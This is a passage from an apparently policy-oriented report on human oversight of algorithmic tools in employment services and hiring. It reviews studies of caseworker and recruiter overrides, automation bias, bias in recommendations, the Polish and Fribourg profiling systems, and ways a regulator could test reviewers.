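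The relative importance of the five rights is therefore different here. Notice alone is nearly worthless to people who have to comply anyway. Explanation and correction matter more, but they must come before the deadline for applying, whereas Colorado's 30 days start only once a decision has gone against the person. An appeal works only if the penalty is delayed until the appeal is decided, because someone who wins the benefit back after two months may already have missed a rent payment.

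An opt-out is the most contentious form of control. Governments attach conditions to benefits so that people who can work look for work, and a right to ignore every referral would defeat that purpose. But jobseekers could opt out of the software and still have to apply for suitable vacancies that a caseworker chose without it. They would then at least be able to tell the caseworker why a vacancy was wrong for them.

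## Does a human reviewer improve on the recommendation?

Whether a person should have the final say depends partly on whether their overrides correct bad recommendations more often than they spoil good ones. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation, whether from agreement or automation bias, does not improve the results.

### How to judge an override

An override is hard to judge because we see only the outcome of the caseworker's choice, not what would have happened under the software's recommendation. Suppose the software recommends leaving a jobseeker to search alone, and the caseworker sends her on a course instead. If she finds work after four months, nobody knows whether she would have found it after three without the course. Comparing overridden cases with the others doesn't help much, because caseworkers choose which cases to override, and the jobseekers in those cases probably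 differ from the rest.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way around this problem for bail judges. Their method requires a record of everyone's score, so that researchers can work out what the software alone would have done. Cases must also reach reviewers more or less at random, so that each reviewer gets a similar mix of people and differences in results come from the reviewers.

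Researchers fill the remaining gap by extrapolation. In an invented example, they want to know how many people above the software's cut-off would find work if all of them searched alone. No caseworker lets all of them search alone, but some let 80% do so, and 62% of those left alone find work. When caseworkers let 90% search alone, 60% of those left alone find work. Extending the line to 100% gives 58%, the result the software would have achieved.

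Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events.

### The Swedish employment service

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) applies the same method to 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made at Sweden's public employment service in 2022. Jobseekers book a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get. The caseworker decides whether each person should search alone or enter a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Other organisations provide the programmes, and a separate unit checks that people are applying for jobs, so caseworkers affect the results almost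 entirely through this one decision.

The software used 26 pieces of information to predict whether someone would find work within six months, and recommended programmes for people with low scores. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score. The model was fairly weak. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and relied heavily on averages for the jobseeker's postcode. The service replaced it in April 2023.

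Caseworkers overrode 13.5% of the recommendations. They disagreed 9% of the time when the software advised leaving someone to search alone, and 54% of the time when it recommended a programme. Most overrides still gave someone a programme, because the software recommended programmes for so few people. The software would have left 91% of jobseekers to search alone, while the caseworkers left 87%.

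Rambjer first tested whether the overrides directed help to the people who needed it most. If caseworkers picked out the people least able to find work, those left to search alone should do well. With the same share of people left to search alone, the proportion of them who found a full-time job within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' choices than it would have been under the software's.

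This comparison holds the share of people sent to programmes equal, which matters because the caseworkers sent more people than the software did. The group they left to search alone should therefore have been stronger, yet the unadjusted employment rates are almost identical, at 56.5% for the caseworkers and 56.6% for the software.

Only about 20% of caseworkers beat the software on this measure, although 71% beat a random choice. On average, the caseworkers did 0.5 points better than random, and the software did 1.8 points better than random. So the caseworkers knew something about who needed help, but they would have targeted it better by following the recommendations.

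The service's managers had already reduced accuracy before any caseworker was involved. They made the cut-off for a programme depend on how long the person had been unemployed, which moved help away from high-risk people who had only just lost their jobs. The original scores would have done 2.8 points better than random, so the managers' rule lowered accuracy by about 1 point, nearly as much as the caseworkers' overrides did.

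### Need and benefit

Targeting need less well does not prove that the caseworkers chose badly, because the people who most need help are not always the ones who gain most from it. Suppose a training course has one place left and two people could take it:

| | Chance of a job without the course | Chance with the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sara | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Omar | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

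Sara needs help more, but the expected number of jobs is higher if Omar gets the place (0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90) than if she does (0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75). A model that predicted only the first column, even perfectly, would still select Sara. Selecting Omar would also require predicting the second column, which is the harder task that Canada's abandoned targeting system attempted.

Rambjer combines the two aims in a formula for the value of helping someone:

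value = α × (1 − chance of a job without help) + (1 − α) × gain

Here α is the weight that the government puts on need, from 0 to 1. The value is 0.80α + 0.05(1 − α) for Sara and 0.50α + 0.20(1 − α) for Omar. The two are equal when α is one third, so the government should choose Sara if α is higher and Omar if it is lower.

The two aims always lead to the same choice only if the gain from a programme falls steadily as people's chances without it rise. A similar condition holds almost automatically in bail cases, since detention prevents the most misconduct among the defendants most likely to commit it, but it need not hold for training courses. Earlier studies generally found that people at higher risk gain more, but they compared broad groups, and the pattern could easily fail to hold between two people competing for the last place.

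This leaves room for caseworkers to improve on even a perfect forecast of who will stay unemployed. Fredriksson and Rambjer point out in *Prediction versus discretion* that the Swedish software targets risk, but caseworkers may aim at either risk or benefit. If caseworkers had successfully chosen some people who were less at risk but would benefit more, total employment should have risen.

Rambjer estimates that the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months is 1.4 percentage points lower for a caseworker who overrides recommendations at the average rate than for one who never does. The jobseekers' total earnings were also about 3% lower after both six and twelve months. The effect on employment within twelve months was smaller and could be due to chance, and Rambjer had twelve-month data for less than half of the cases.

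The caseworkers used more programmes, and people on courses have less time to look for work, which could explain some of the early fall. But most of it came from which people the caseworkers chose, not how many. Vocational training may take more than a year to show benefits, so the overrides might look better in later data. For now, the most likely explanation is that caseworkers could not tell who would gain from a programme, or expected too much of the programmes in general.

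### The reasons caseworkers gave

Caseworkers had to record a reason when they overrode a recommendation for job search assistance. Rambjer compared the people whom they left to search alone with a benchmark of 55.6%, the estimated employment rate if everyone had searched alone:

| Reason for the override | Jobseekers | Employment rate compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
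| Has a good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already gets help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the help | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

The first two rows support the argument that people know things the data omit. Caseworkers who said someone had good prospects were right more often than chance, so poor forecasting is unlikely to explain the whole loss. But the strongest reason, a job about to start, takes no special insight to discover. The service already asks jobseekers standard questions, and software could use the answers.

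The next two reasons also involve little judgement. Company board members and people receiving help from elsewhere were not eligible for the programme, so the caseworkers were applying rules that the software did not take into account. Rambjer may therefore be counting some rule-following as discretion.

The last row shows that jobseekers who turned down help were much less likely than others to find work. This is awkward for people who want jobseekers to have control, but it does not show that the programme would have helped those who declined, because whatever made them decline may also have kept them out of work.

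An employment service that wanted to rely on its best caseworkers would find it hard to identify them. Those who beat the software had no more experience and no higher pay than the others, though they overrode it less often. Overall, 43% of their jobseekers were in full-time work within six months, compared with 37.5% of the other caseworkers' jobseekers. This comparison is partly circular because Rambjer sorted the caseworkers by the employment rate among people left to search alone, who make up most of their cases. A caseworker who happened to get stronger jobseekers would therefore look better on both measures.

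### Immigrants and natives

The overrides also changed which groups got help. The software recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. After adjusting for the two groups' different job prospects, Rambjer finds a gap of about 7 percentage points, which he describes as bias in favour of immigrants. The caseworkers gave programmes to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives. They narrowed the gap mostly by adding natives, and they removed few immigrants.

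At their average rate, overrides reduced the share of natives who found full-time work within six months by about 1.6 points, with no clear change for immigrants. Natives did worse even though they got more help. A place on a programme is an advantage only if the programme works for the person who gets it. If it mainly takes time away from looking for a job, the software favoured immigrants less than the gap in access suggests, and the caseworkers made access more equal without making natives better off.

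The caseworkers did not make access more equal in every respect. The software recommended programmes slightly more often for women (9.7%) than for men (8.4%). The caseworkers reversed this, giving programmes to 12.3% of women and 14.3% of men.

### Managers who hired against a test

Overrides seem to do harm in hiring too, at least for simple jobs. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. New workers stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced it. This mattered because the firms paid for several weeks of training, and half of the workers whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days.

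Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. Hoffman and colleagues count one exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the most the manager could have made. Suppose three applicants rated green and two rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for two jobs. A manager who hires both yellows passes over three greens twice, which makes six exceptions, the maximum. A manager who hires one green and one yellow passes over two greens once, which makes two exceptions, a rate of 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

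Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation above the average went with jobs that were 6% to 7% shorter. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired at least as well as the others.

This design is weaker than the Swedish one, because the firms did not assign applicants to managers at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down offers would seem to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants, and found the same pattern when they kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires.

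They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but who started work in a later month. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with reds chosen ahead of them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. If the managers' exceptions had reflected better knowledge, the people chosen first should have stayed longer.

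Managers who made more exceptions did not get faster workers in return for shorter stays, at least among the quarter or so of hires whose output per hour Hoffman and colleagues could measure. But the workers each did one simple task and did not work in teams, and interviews may well reveal more about candidates for skilled jobs. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

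The study does not show that a ban on exceptions would improve hiring. It compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, and some managers may have had good reasons for their exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limits on discretion could demoralise managers and hold back those who have useful information the test doesn't capture.

### What caseworkers and jobseekers can forecast

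People might override recommendations badly because they know too little or because they misuse what they know. One way to tell these apart is to examine forecasts people make without seeing a recommendation. In *Predicting Re-Employment*, Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023) collected three forecasts of whether each of 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany in 2012 and 2013 would find a job within about six months. The forecasts came from the caseworker, the jobseeker and a model trained on the previous year's records.

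| Forecast by | Correct | Share expected to find a job |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 64.7% | 67% |
| Jobseekers | 63.0% | almost 80% |
| Caseworkers | 59.7% | 53% |

The sample is too small to rule out that these differences in accuracy are due to chance. About 53% of the jobseekers found work, so a forecast of "yes" for everyone would have been right that often. The caseworkers expected about the right number of people to find jobs but were often wrong about which ones. Jobseekers were too hopeful, and nearly half said they were completely certain to find a job.

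Because they were cautious, the caseworkers were the least likely to predict a job for someone who then stayed unemployed, which is the worse error if a service wants to reach everyone at risk. But developers can make a model more cautious by raising the probability it needs to reach before it predicts a job. When van den Berg and colleagues adjusted the model to correctly identify the same share of people who found work as the caseworkers did, it wrongly predicted a job for 34% of those who did not find work, compared with 43% for the caseworkers.

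The most accurate rule predicted a job only when both the model and the jobseeker did, and it was right 66.2% of the time. When the researchers fed the forecasts of the model, the jobseeker and the caseworker into one formula, it produced this same rule, and the caseworker's forecast never changed the result. In a later version of the paper, van den Berg and colleagues (2024) conclude that jobseekers, and to a lesser extent caseworkers, sometimes know things the model does not.

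These results support giving control to the person being matched, who seems to have more to add to the data than the official does. However, jobseekers might answer less honestly if their answers affected the help they got. In this study they spoke to a survey company that promised confidentiality, and the researchers recommend that employment services not ask the question themselves.

Other evidence is more favourable to caseworkers. In *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found that counsellors at the Flemish employment service appear to have valuable information about people's job prospects that the risk score does not capture.

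Rambjer objects that neither the German nor the Flemish study accounts for the effect of caseworkers' decisions on the outcomes. If a caseworker expects someone to stay unemployed and arranges help that works, a sound forecast appears in the records as an error. This could make caseworkers look worse than they are.

Even if caseworkers have useful information, overriding the recommendation can make the result worse. They may weigh that information inconsistently, as the experts did in the older research on formulas and judgement, or act on misleading impressions as well as good ones. The Swedish caseworkers fit this description, since they did better than chance but worse than the software.

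### Recruiters and the gender gap on a Danish job site

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers concerns fairness. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, which also recruits for employers. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people for each vacancy. The search results hide names, photos and gender. Since 2023, the recruiters have first seen a software-generated list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip.

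Like New York City's auditors, Kaya and Bogers compared selection rates, dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. To judge the software alone, they assumed it would contact the same number of candidates as the recruiter did, choosing its own top candidates.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.699 |
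| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

For recruiters who used the list, the ratio was 0.791 among the candidates they took from it and 0.876 among those they found afterwards in their own searches. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software learned a bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos.

The recruiters' lists were fairly clearly more balanced than the software's. It is less clear that combining the two works best, because recruiters chose whether to use the software's list for each vacancy, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. The software's own choices had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters used its list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The vacancies where recruiters used the list may therefore have been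 more balanced to begin with, by about 0.03. That is most of the 0.04 difference between recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it. A trial that showed the list for a random half of vacancies would settle whether using it improves balance.

The ratio also does not account for qualifications. It compares all the women in the database with all the men, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if every recruiter were impartial. But occupation cannot explain the whole gap, because men had the advantage within 85% of the 87 job categories. In childcare, for example, women had 64% of the CVs, but recruiters contacted them at 0.73 times the rate for men.

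Jobindex does not learn whom the employers hire, so the study cannot show whether the more balanced lists led to better or worse hires. The closest measure is how many candidates replied that they were interested. Vacancies with more balanced lists got no fewer positive replies, but these replies don't show what employers thought of the candidates.

### Whether the findings conflict

The Danish result is compatible with the Swedish and American ones because the studies measured different outcomes. Rambjer measured who got help and who found work, Hoffman and colleagues measured how long workers stayed, and Kaya and Bogers measured the balance of a list. A recruiter could make a list more balanced but less accurate, and the Danish data would show only the improvement in balance. In Rambjer's study, the only one to measure both kinds of result, caseworkers narrowed the gap between immigrants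 and natives, while employment fell.

Whether the Swedish overrides were an improvement overall therefore depends on how much one values equal access. Someone who values it highly could accept a loss of 1.4 points in employment within six months. But the case for accepting that loss is weak if the natives who gained access did not benefit from the programmes.

The reviewers also had different tasks. Swedish caseworkers and the managers in the hiring study replaced the software's choice with their own, so each override discarded whatever was correct in the score. The Danish recruiters could add people the software had left out, and the candidates they added were the most balanced group. A second search can find people a ranking missed, even if the searcher is no better than the software at choosing between two candidates.

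At least for routine cases, these findings weaken the argument that a person must decide because the system is missing relevant facts. Caseworkers do learn such facts, for example that a jobseeker has a job starting next month, but on average their overrides still made targeting worse. Anyone who uses the other arguments for human decisions to justify letting Swedish caseworkers override freely would have to accept somewhat lower employment, at least in the first six months.

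## Do reviewers judge for themselves?

A reviewer can protect candidates from a bad recommendation only by forming their own view, and even then they may judge badly, as many of the Swedish caseworkers did. Some reviewers follow the software too readily, some ignore it, and some react to it in ways nobody intended.

### Following too readily

Automation bias may get worse as software improves, because checking good advice seldom turns up a mistake. Dell'Acqua sets out this idea in a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and examining a CV closely enough to be certain takes effort equal to C on the same scale. The recruiter makes that effort only if the software leaves enough doubt, which means that its estimate of the chance that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C.

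Suppose C is 0.1. Weak software assigns every candidate a chance of either 20% or 80%, so the recruiter examines every CV and makes no mistakes. Better software assigns every candidate either 5% or 95%, so the recruiter examines no CVs and gets 5% of decisions wrong. With perfect software there are again no mistakes. As the software improves, the accuracy of the recruiter and software together can therefore fall before it rises.

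Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to judge only whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. One group, chosen at random, worked alone. The others got advice and were told how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice. The results cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

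| Accuracy of the advice | Recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

The paper is best known for finding that recruiters did worse with the better of the two imperfect programs, but the evidence for that is thin. The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker program did better by about 0.2 points, a borderline result.

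The recruiters with the 85% program were also paying attention. They rejected its advice about a quarter of the time and spent almost as long on each application as recruiters who had no advice. If they had followed its advice every time, they would have been right in 85% of cases instead of 74%. In the model, a recruiter who looks closely is always right, but recruiters working alone got more than a quarter of their decisions wrong.

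The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% program spent ten seconds longer on each application than those working alone, which suggests that people look harder when they know the software is often wrong. However, this group both got worse advice and knew it was worse, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a warning about errors would have the same effect by itself.

Whether reviewers follow the software matters more when its advice is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job candidates. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. All the candidates were men. The researchers matched the white and non-white candidates on quality, and signalled race through names and membership of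 student and heritage groups.

The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them set the bias. One version copied the biases of real language models, so the advice for well-paid jobs favoured white over Black candidates about 84% of the time. In the most extreme versions, the advice always favoured one group. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no advice or balanced advice. When the advice was biased, they chose the favoured group more often, up to 90% of the time.

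Hiring experience made no clear difference. People who thought the advice was poor or unimportant were less influenced by it, but still followed it in some conditions. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Wilson said in a University of Washington press release quoted by HR Dive.

This test is unusual because the CVs were matched. If two candidates are equally good, accepting the recommendation does the employer no harm, and a reviewer has no particular reason to refuse it. The discrimination is visible only across many such choices. A conscientious recruiter who checks every recommendation on its merits could therefore pass on the bias in full.

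Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task, such as adding up numbers for five minutes, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

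About a third of the participants, chosen at random, decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference, because participants gave the two programs' grades equal weight. That weight was small. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this was enough to change who got chosen. Participants deciding alone favoured women. With the fair program that preference disappeared, and with the generic one they favoured men.

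The rates at which people followed the software differ so much between the two experiments that neither can be true of reviewers in general. The Washington participants compared matched candidates who differed in little except race and the software's recommendation. The European participants could also compare age, education, income and an interview score, and they had their own preferences about each. But a biased program shifted the results towards the group it favoured in both experiments, so frequent disagreement with the software does not show that reviewers have stopped its bias.

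### The Polish job centres

Poland ran a system of this kind nationally. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used a program to put unemployed people into one of three categories, called profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a yearly report on digital rights, the program scored each answer from 0 to 8 and added up the scores. Some answers came from an interview that sounded open, but a clerk who asked about the main obstacle to finding work had to pick one of 22 listed answers, according to an article published by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. The article reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which gave access to the least help.

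Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

The clerks may not have trusted the program at all, so automation bias may not explain why they accepted its results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. People may accept a result they don't believe because changing it takes time, or because they would have to justify the change to a manager. If that is why the clerks accepted the results, teaching them about automation bias would have done little good.

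The count of changed profiles may also have missed some resistance. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have picked different answers in the interview, and the records would then show agreement with the computer. The system ended after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used. The court did not base its ruling on the clerks' failure to correct the system.

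### Ignoring the advice

A reviewer who ignores the software judges independently, but the employer or employment service then gets no benefit from the software, and nobody reviews its output. Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as showing more algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on software, than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either program every time.

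*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes an early Swiss pilot in which software predicted how a jobseeker would fare after each available programme and suggested the best one. A random half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices received these suggestions but remained free to choose. They largely ignored the suggestions, so the pilot had no measurable effect on jobseekers' employment.

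That result is almost no evidence of how good the suggestions were, because hardly anyone acted on them. An employment service that looked only at employment rates might have concluded, without good evidence, that the software was useless or that human review had worked.

Ignoring advice can also look like agreement. In Sweden, the software recommended a programme for about 9% of jobseekers, and caseworkers gave one to about 13%. Suppose a caseworker never looked at the recommendation and picked 13% of people at random. The expected rate of agreement is:

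(0.91 × 0.87) + (0.09 × 0.13) = 0.80

A hypothetical caseworker who never read the software's output would still agree with it 80% of the time. The real caseworkers agreed 86.5% of the time. Much of their apparent compliance could therefore be coincidence, which occurs whenever the software and the caseworker both give most people the same answer.

Sometimes ignoring the software is sensible. In a later project in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers had to fill in an extra questionnaire to get a prediction. They found it cumbersome, and most refused to do it until their supervisors made it more or less compulsory. The predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%.

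### Responding in a way nobody intended

The Fribourg project produced a stranger result when caseworkers did take part. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers. After a first meeting, the software predicted how many days each person would take to find work. Caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their jobseekers, shown on a coloured scale like a barometer. The aim was to spot people at risk of long unemployment and help them early.

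Caseworkers did the opposite. When the software predicted 90 days or less, showing the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within a month by about 6 percentage points. When it predicted more than 180 days, that chance did not clearly change. Caseworkers did not change how often they imposed penalties, assigned people to programmes or required applications.

The extra meetings seem to have helped. Among people with short predictions, the share who left unemployment for a job within three months was about 7 percentage points higher when the caseworker had seen the prediction. Their later earnings were no lower. By twelve months, the advantage over people with middling predictions was only about 2 points and could be due to chance.

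Arni and Körtner explain the pattern by caseworkers' wish to avoid blame. Swiss employment offices are judged mainly on how quickly people return to work, and supervisors discuss individual cases with caseworkers. If someone stays unemployed for a long time, the caseworker can normally say that the case was difficult. A prediction of 60 days weakens that excuse, so the caseworker works harder to get the person into a job by then, while a prediction of 300 days gives the caseworker an excuse in advance.

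In their model, the supervisor expects a case to end within a benchmark of κ × p days, where p is the prediction and κ says how strict the supervisor is. The caseworker expects the case to last b days without extra effort, and effort e, between 0 and 1, shortens this to b × (1 − e). To meet the benchmark, the caseworker needs:

e = 1 − κp / b

Suppose κ = 1 and the caseworker expects a jobseeker to need 75 days. If the software predicts 60 days, the caseworker needs an effort of 1 − 60/75 = 0.2 to avoid blame. If it predicts 72 days, 0.04 is enough, and if it predicts 200 days, no extra effort is needed. But if the caseworker expects the case to take 300 days and the software predicts 60, the required effort is 0.8, and the caseworker may decide that the target is out of reach and not try.

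The model therefore implies that caseworkers should react most when they and the software both predict a short spell. That is roughly what happened. In those cases, seeing the software's prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points.

Caseworkers held more early meetings with people expected to find work quickly only when the software gave them a numerical prediction. When they saw no prediction, they did not do this for the people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against the more familiar explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases because those cases make their results look good.

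Blame is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly. It only works if supervisors look at the predictions, which is an assumption of the model. Arni and Körtner also had no data on whom the caseworkers thought they could help most, so a short prediction may instead have persuaded caseworkers that another meeting would help. An employment service could test the blame explanation by hiding the predictions from supervisors in a random half of its offices. If blame is the reason for the extra meetings, they should disappear in those offices.

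The software in Fribourg changed which jobseekers caseworkers gave their time to, even though the caseworkers would have met most tests of meaningful review. They had full authority, met every jobseeker in person and formed their own view before seeing the software's prediction. The software predicted a number of days and recommended no action, so they also had nothing to override.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

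Green (2022) draws a harsher conclusion from findings of this kind, arguing that most research suggests people cannot reliably oversee government software in the way policies require. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that require such oversight, and finds that they rely on people being able to provide it, an assumption nobody had properly tested.

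Critics also argue that such rules do harm. Requiring a person to approve the results allows a government to use a faulty program that it would not dare to let decide alone. It also gives the public a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result, who may have had neither the time nor the information to object.

Poland fits this description fairly well. The system looked advisory because officials could change a profile, but in practice they nearly always kept the computer's category. The Fribourg experiment adds the complication that a program can distort officials' work even when they don't defer to it, though Green's argument doesn't depend on this.

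Green would require an agency to justify in writing why the software suits the task and give evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could not use the software until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Private employers have no obvious equivalent of public approval, so in recruitment a regulator would have to review and approve the justification. Rejecting a program because its reviewers are weak could also leave decisions to officials who do worse alone, so a fair test has to compare the combined system with what it would replace.

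Defenders of human oversight reply that most failures come from reviewers' bad working conditions, which employers can fix. They usually propose training reviewers, giving them time and authority, and monitoring how often they override the AI.

The evidence for training is mixed. In the Washington experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. Those participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But a plain warning that the software might discriminate had no detectable effect on the European professionals. In interviews afterwards, some said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight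 of automated decision-making* (2025) includes expertise among the things a reviewer needs. Expertise is hard to acquire without such feedback, which is rare in hiring because employers don't learn how rejected candidates would have done.

Reviewers need time, but extra time helps only if they use it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could take as long as they liked within the hour, but those with the 85% program spent only 19 seconds on each application. The same is true of the authority to overrule the software, which the Polish clerks had but rarely used. Some of the European professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so this authority may not protect candidates when the bias suits the employer.

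Defenders can also say that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links oversight to accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. Those purposes are a reason to keep a person involved even if they correct few mistakes, but a weak one if the person approves results without looking, because such a reviewer gives candidates no answer and little empathy.

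### What a regulator would have to measure

Legal tests of meaningful review mostly cover whether the reviewer has the authority, training, information and time to disagree. A regulator needs evidence of the reviewer's behaviour to know whether they actually review cases. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is not enough on its own. If software is wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect reviewer overrides it 5% of the time, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything without checking could have a similar rate.

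One way to get better evidence is to plant errors. The tester takes 100 real cases and alters the software's output in ten of them, for example by deleting a licence that the candidate holds. Two reviewers then each override ten recommendations:

| | Planted errors overridden (of 10) | Sound recommendations overridden (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 8 | 2 |
| Reviewer B | 1 | 9 |

Suppose reviewers A and B each override the software in 10 of 100 cases, but only A is checking its output. B catches no more errors than someone choosing ten cases at random. A tester could plant errors in the output and measure how many each reviewer catches, but would have to restore the correct output before any decision took effect, so that no candidate lost an interview because of the test.

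An employer could measure how far the software shapes reviewers' ordinary judgements by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases, as Fribourg did. Planted errors only show whether reviewers catch mistakes. If recruiters invite 40% of low-scoring candidates when they can't see the score and 15% when they can, seeing the score lowers the invitation rate by 25 percentage points. A large effect is not necessarily bad, since the score may be right. But the comparison would show a court or regulator how much influence the software has, which the files alone cannot.

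The regulator would also need results by group, because the Washington participants could defend each choice and still discriminate overall. For an employment service, it would need to know how caseworkers spent their time as well as what they formally decided. The Fribourg effect appeared only in the dates of meetings, so an audit of overrides would have missed it.

Small employers could not produce these figures alone. With 50 planted errors, a reviewer who catches half of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. A firm that hires three people a year will never reach 50. Vendors could run the tests across many clients, but they have an interest in good results, so a regulator would have to set the method and be able to repeat the tests.

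There is no agreed pass mark for human reviewers. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes a rule for the worst cases: nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. Under this rule, an employer whose reviewers missed nearly every planted error could no longer cite them as a safeguard. The employer would have to improve the review or justify the software as if the software decided alone.

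## Do job recommendations leave jobseekers better off?

Job recommendations may not help jobseekers, even when they do no harm. Whether they help depends on what the developers designed them to achieve and on how many other people get the same advice. Suggesting vacancies seems the mildest use of software in matching, because the list goes to the person it concerns, who can ignore it on an ordinary job board. Jobseekers can't safely ignore a referral backed by benefit sanctions, however, and the European Commission's draft treats suggestions based on a profile as high-risk whether or not the jobseeker can ignore them.

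### What the list should rank by

A developer can rank vacancies by how much a jobseeker wants each job, by their chance of getting it, or by the two combined. In an invented example, Lena, an unemployed bookkeeper, could apply for three jobs. Each job's value, in points, is how much better off she would be in that job than if she kept searching.

| Vacancy | Value to Lena | Chance if she applies | Value × chance |
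|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager at a museum | 100 | 2% | 2.0 |
| Bookkeeper at a building firm | 60 | 5% | 3.0 |
| Temporary payroll clerk | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |

Ranking by value puts the museum first and the payroll job last. Ranking by chance reverses that order. The combined ranking puts the building firm first, then the payroll job, then the museum. If Lena has time for only one or two applications, the combined ranking is the best guide because it orders the jobs by how much she gains on average from applying to each.

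Applying also takes time and can lead to disappointment. If we count this as a loss of 2.2 points per application, the museum job isn't worth applying for, even though Lena wants it most. A job with a 2% chance of success must be worth at least 110 points to justify an application (2.2 ÷ 0.02), while one with a 10% chance needs only 22.

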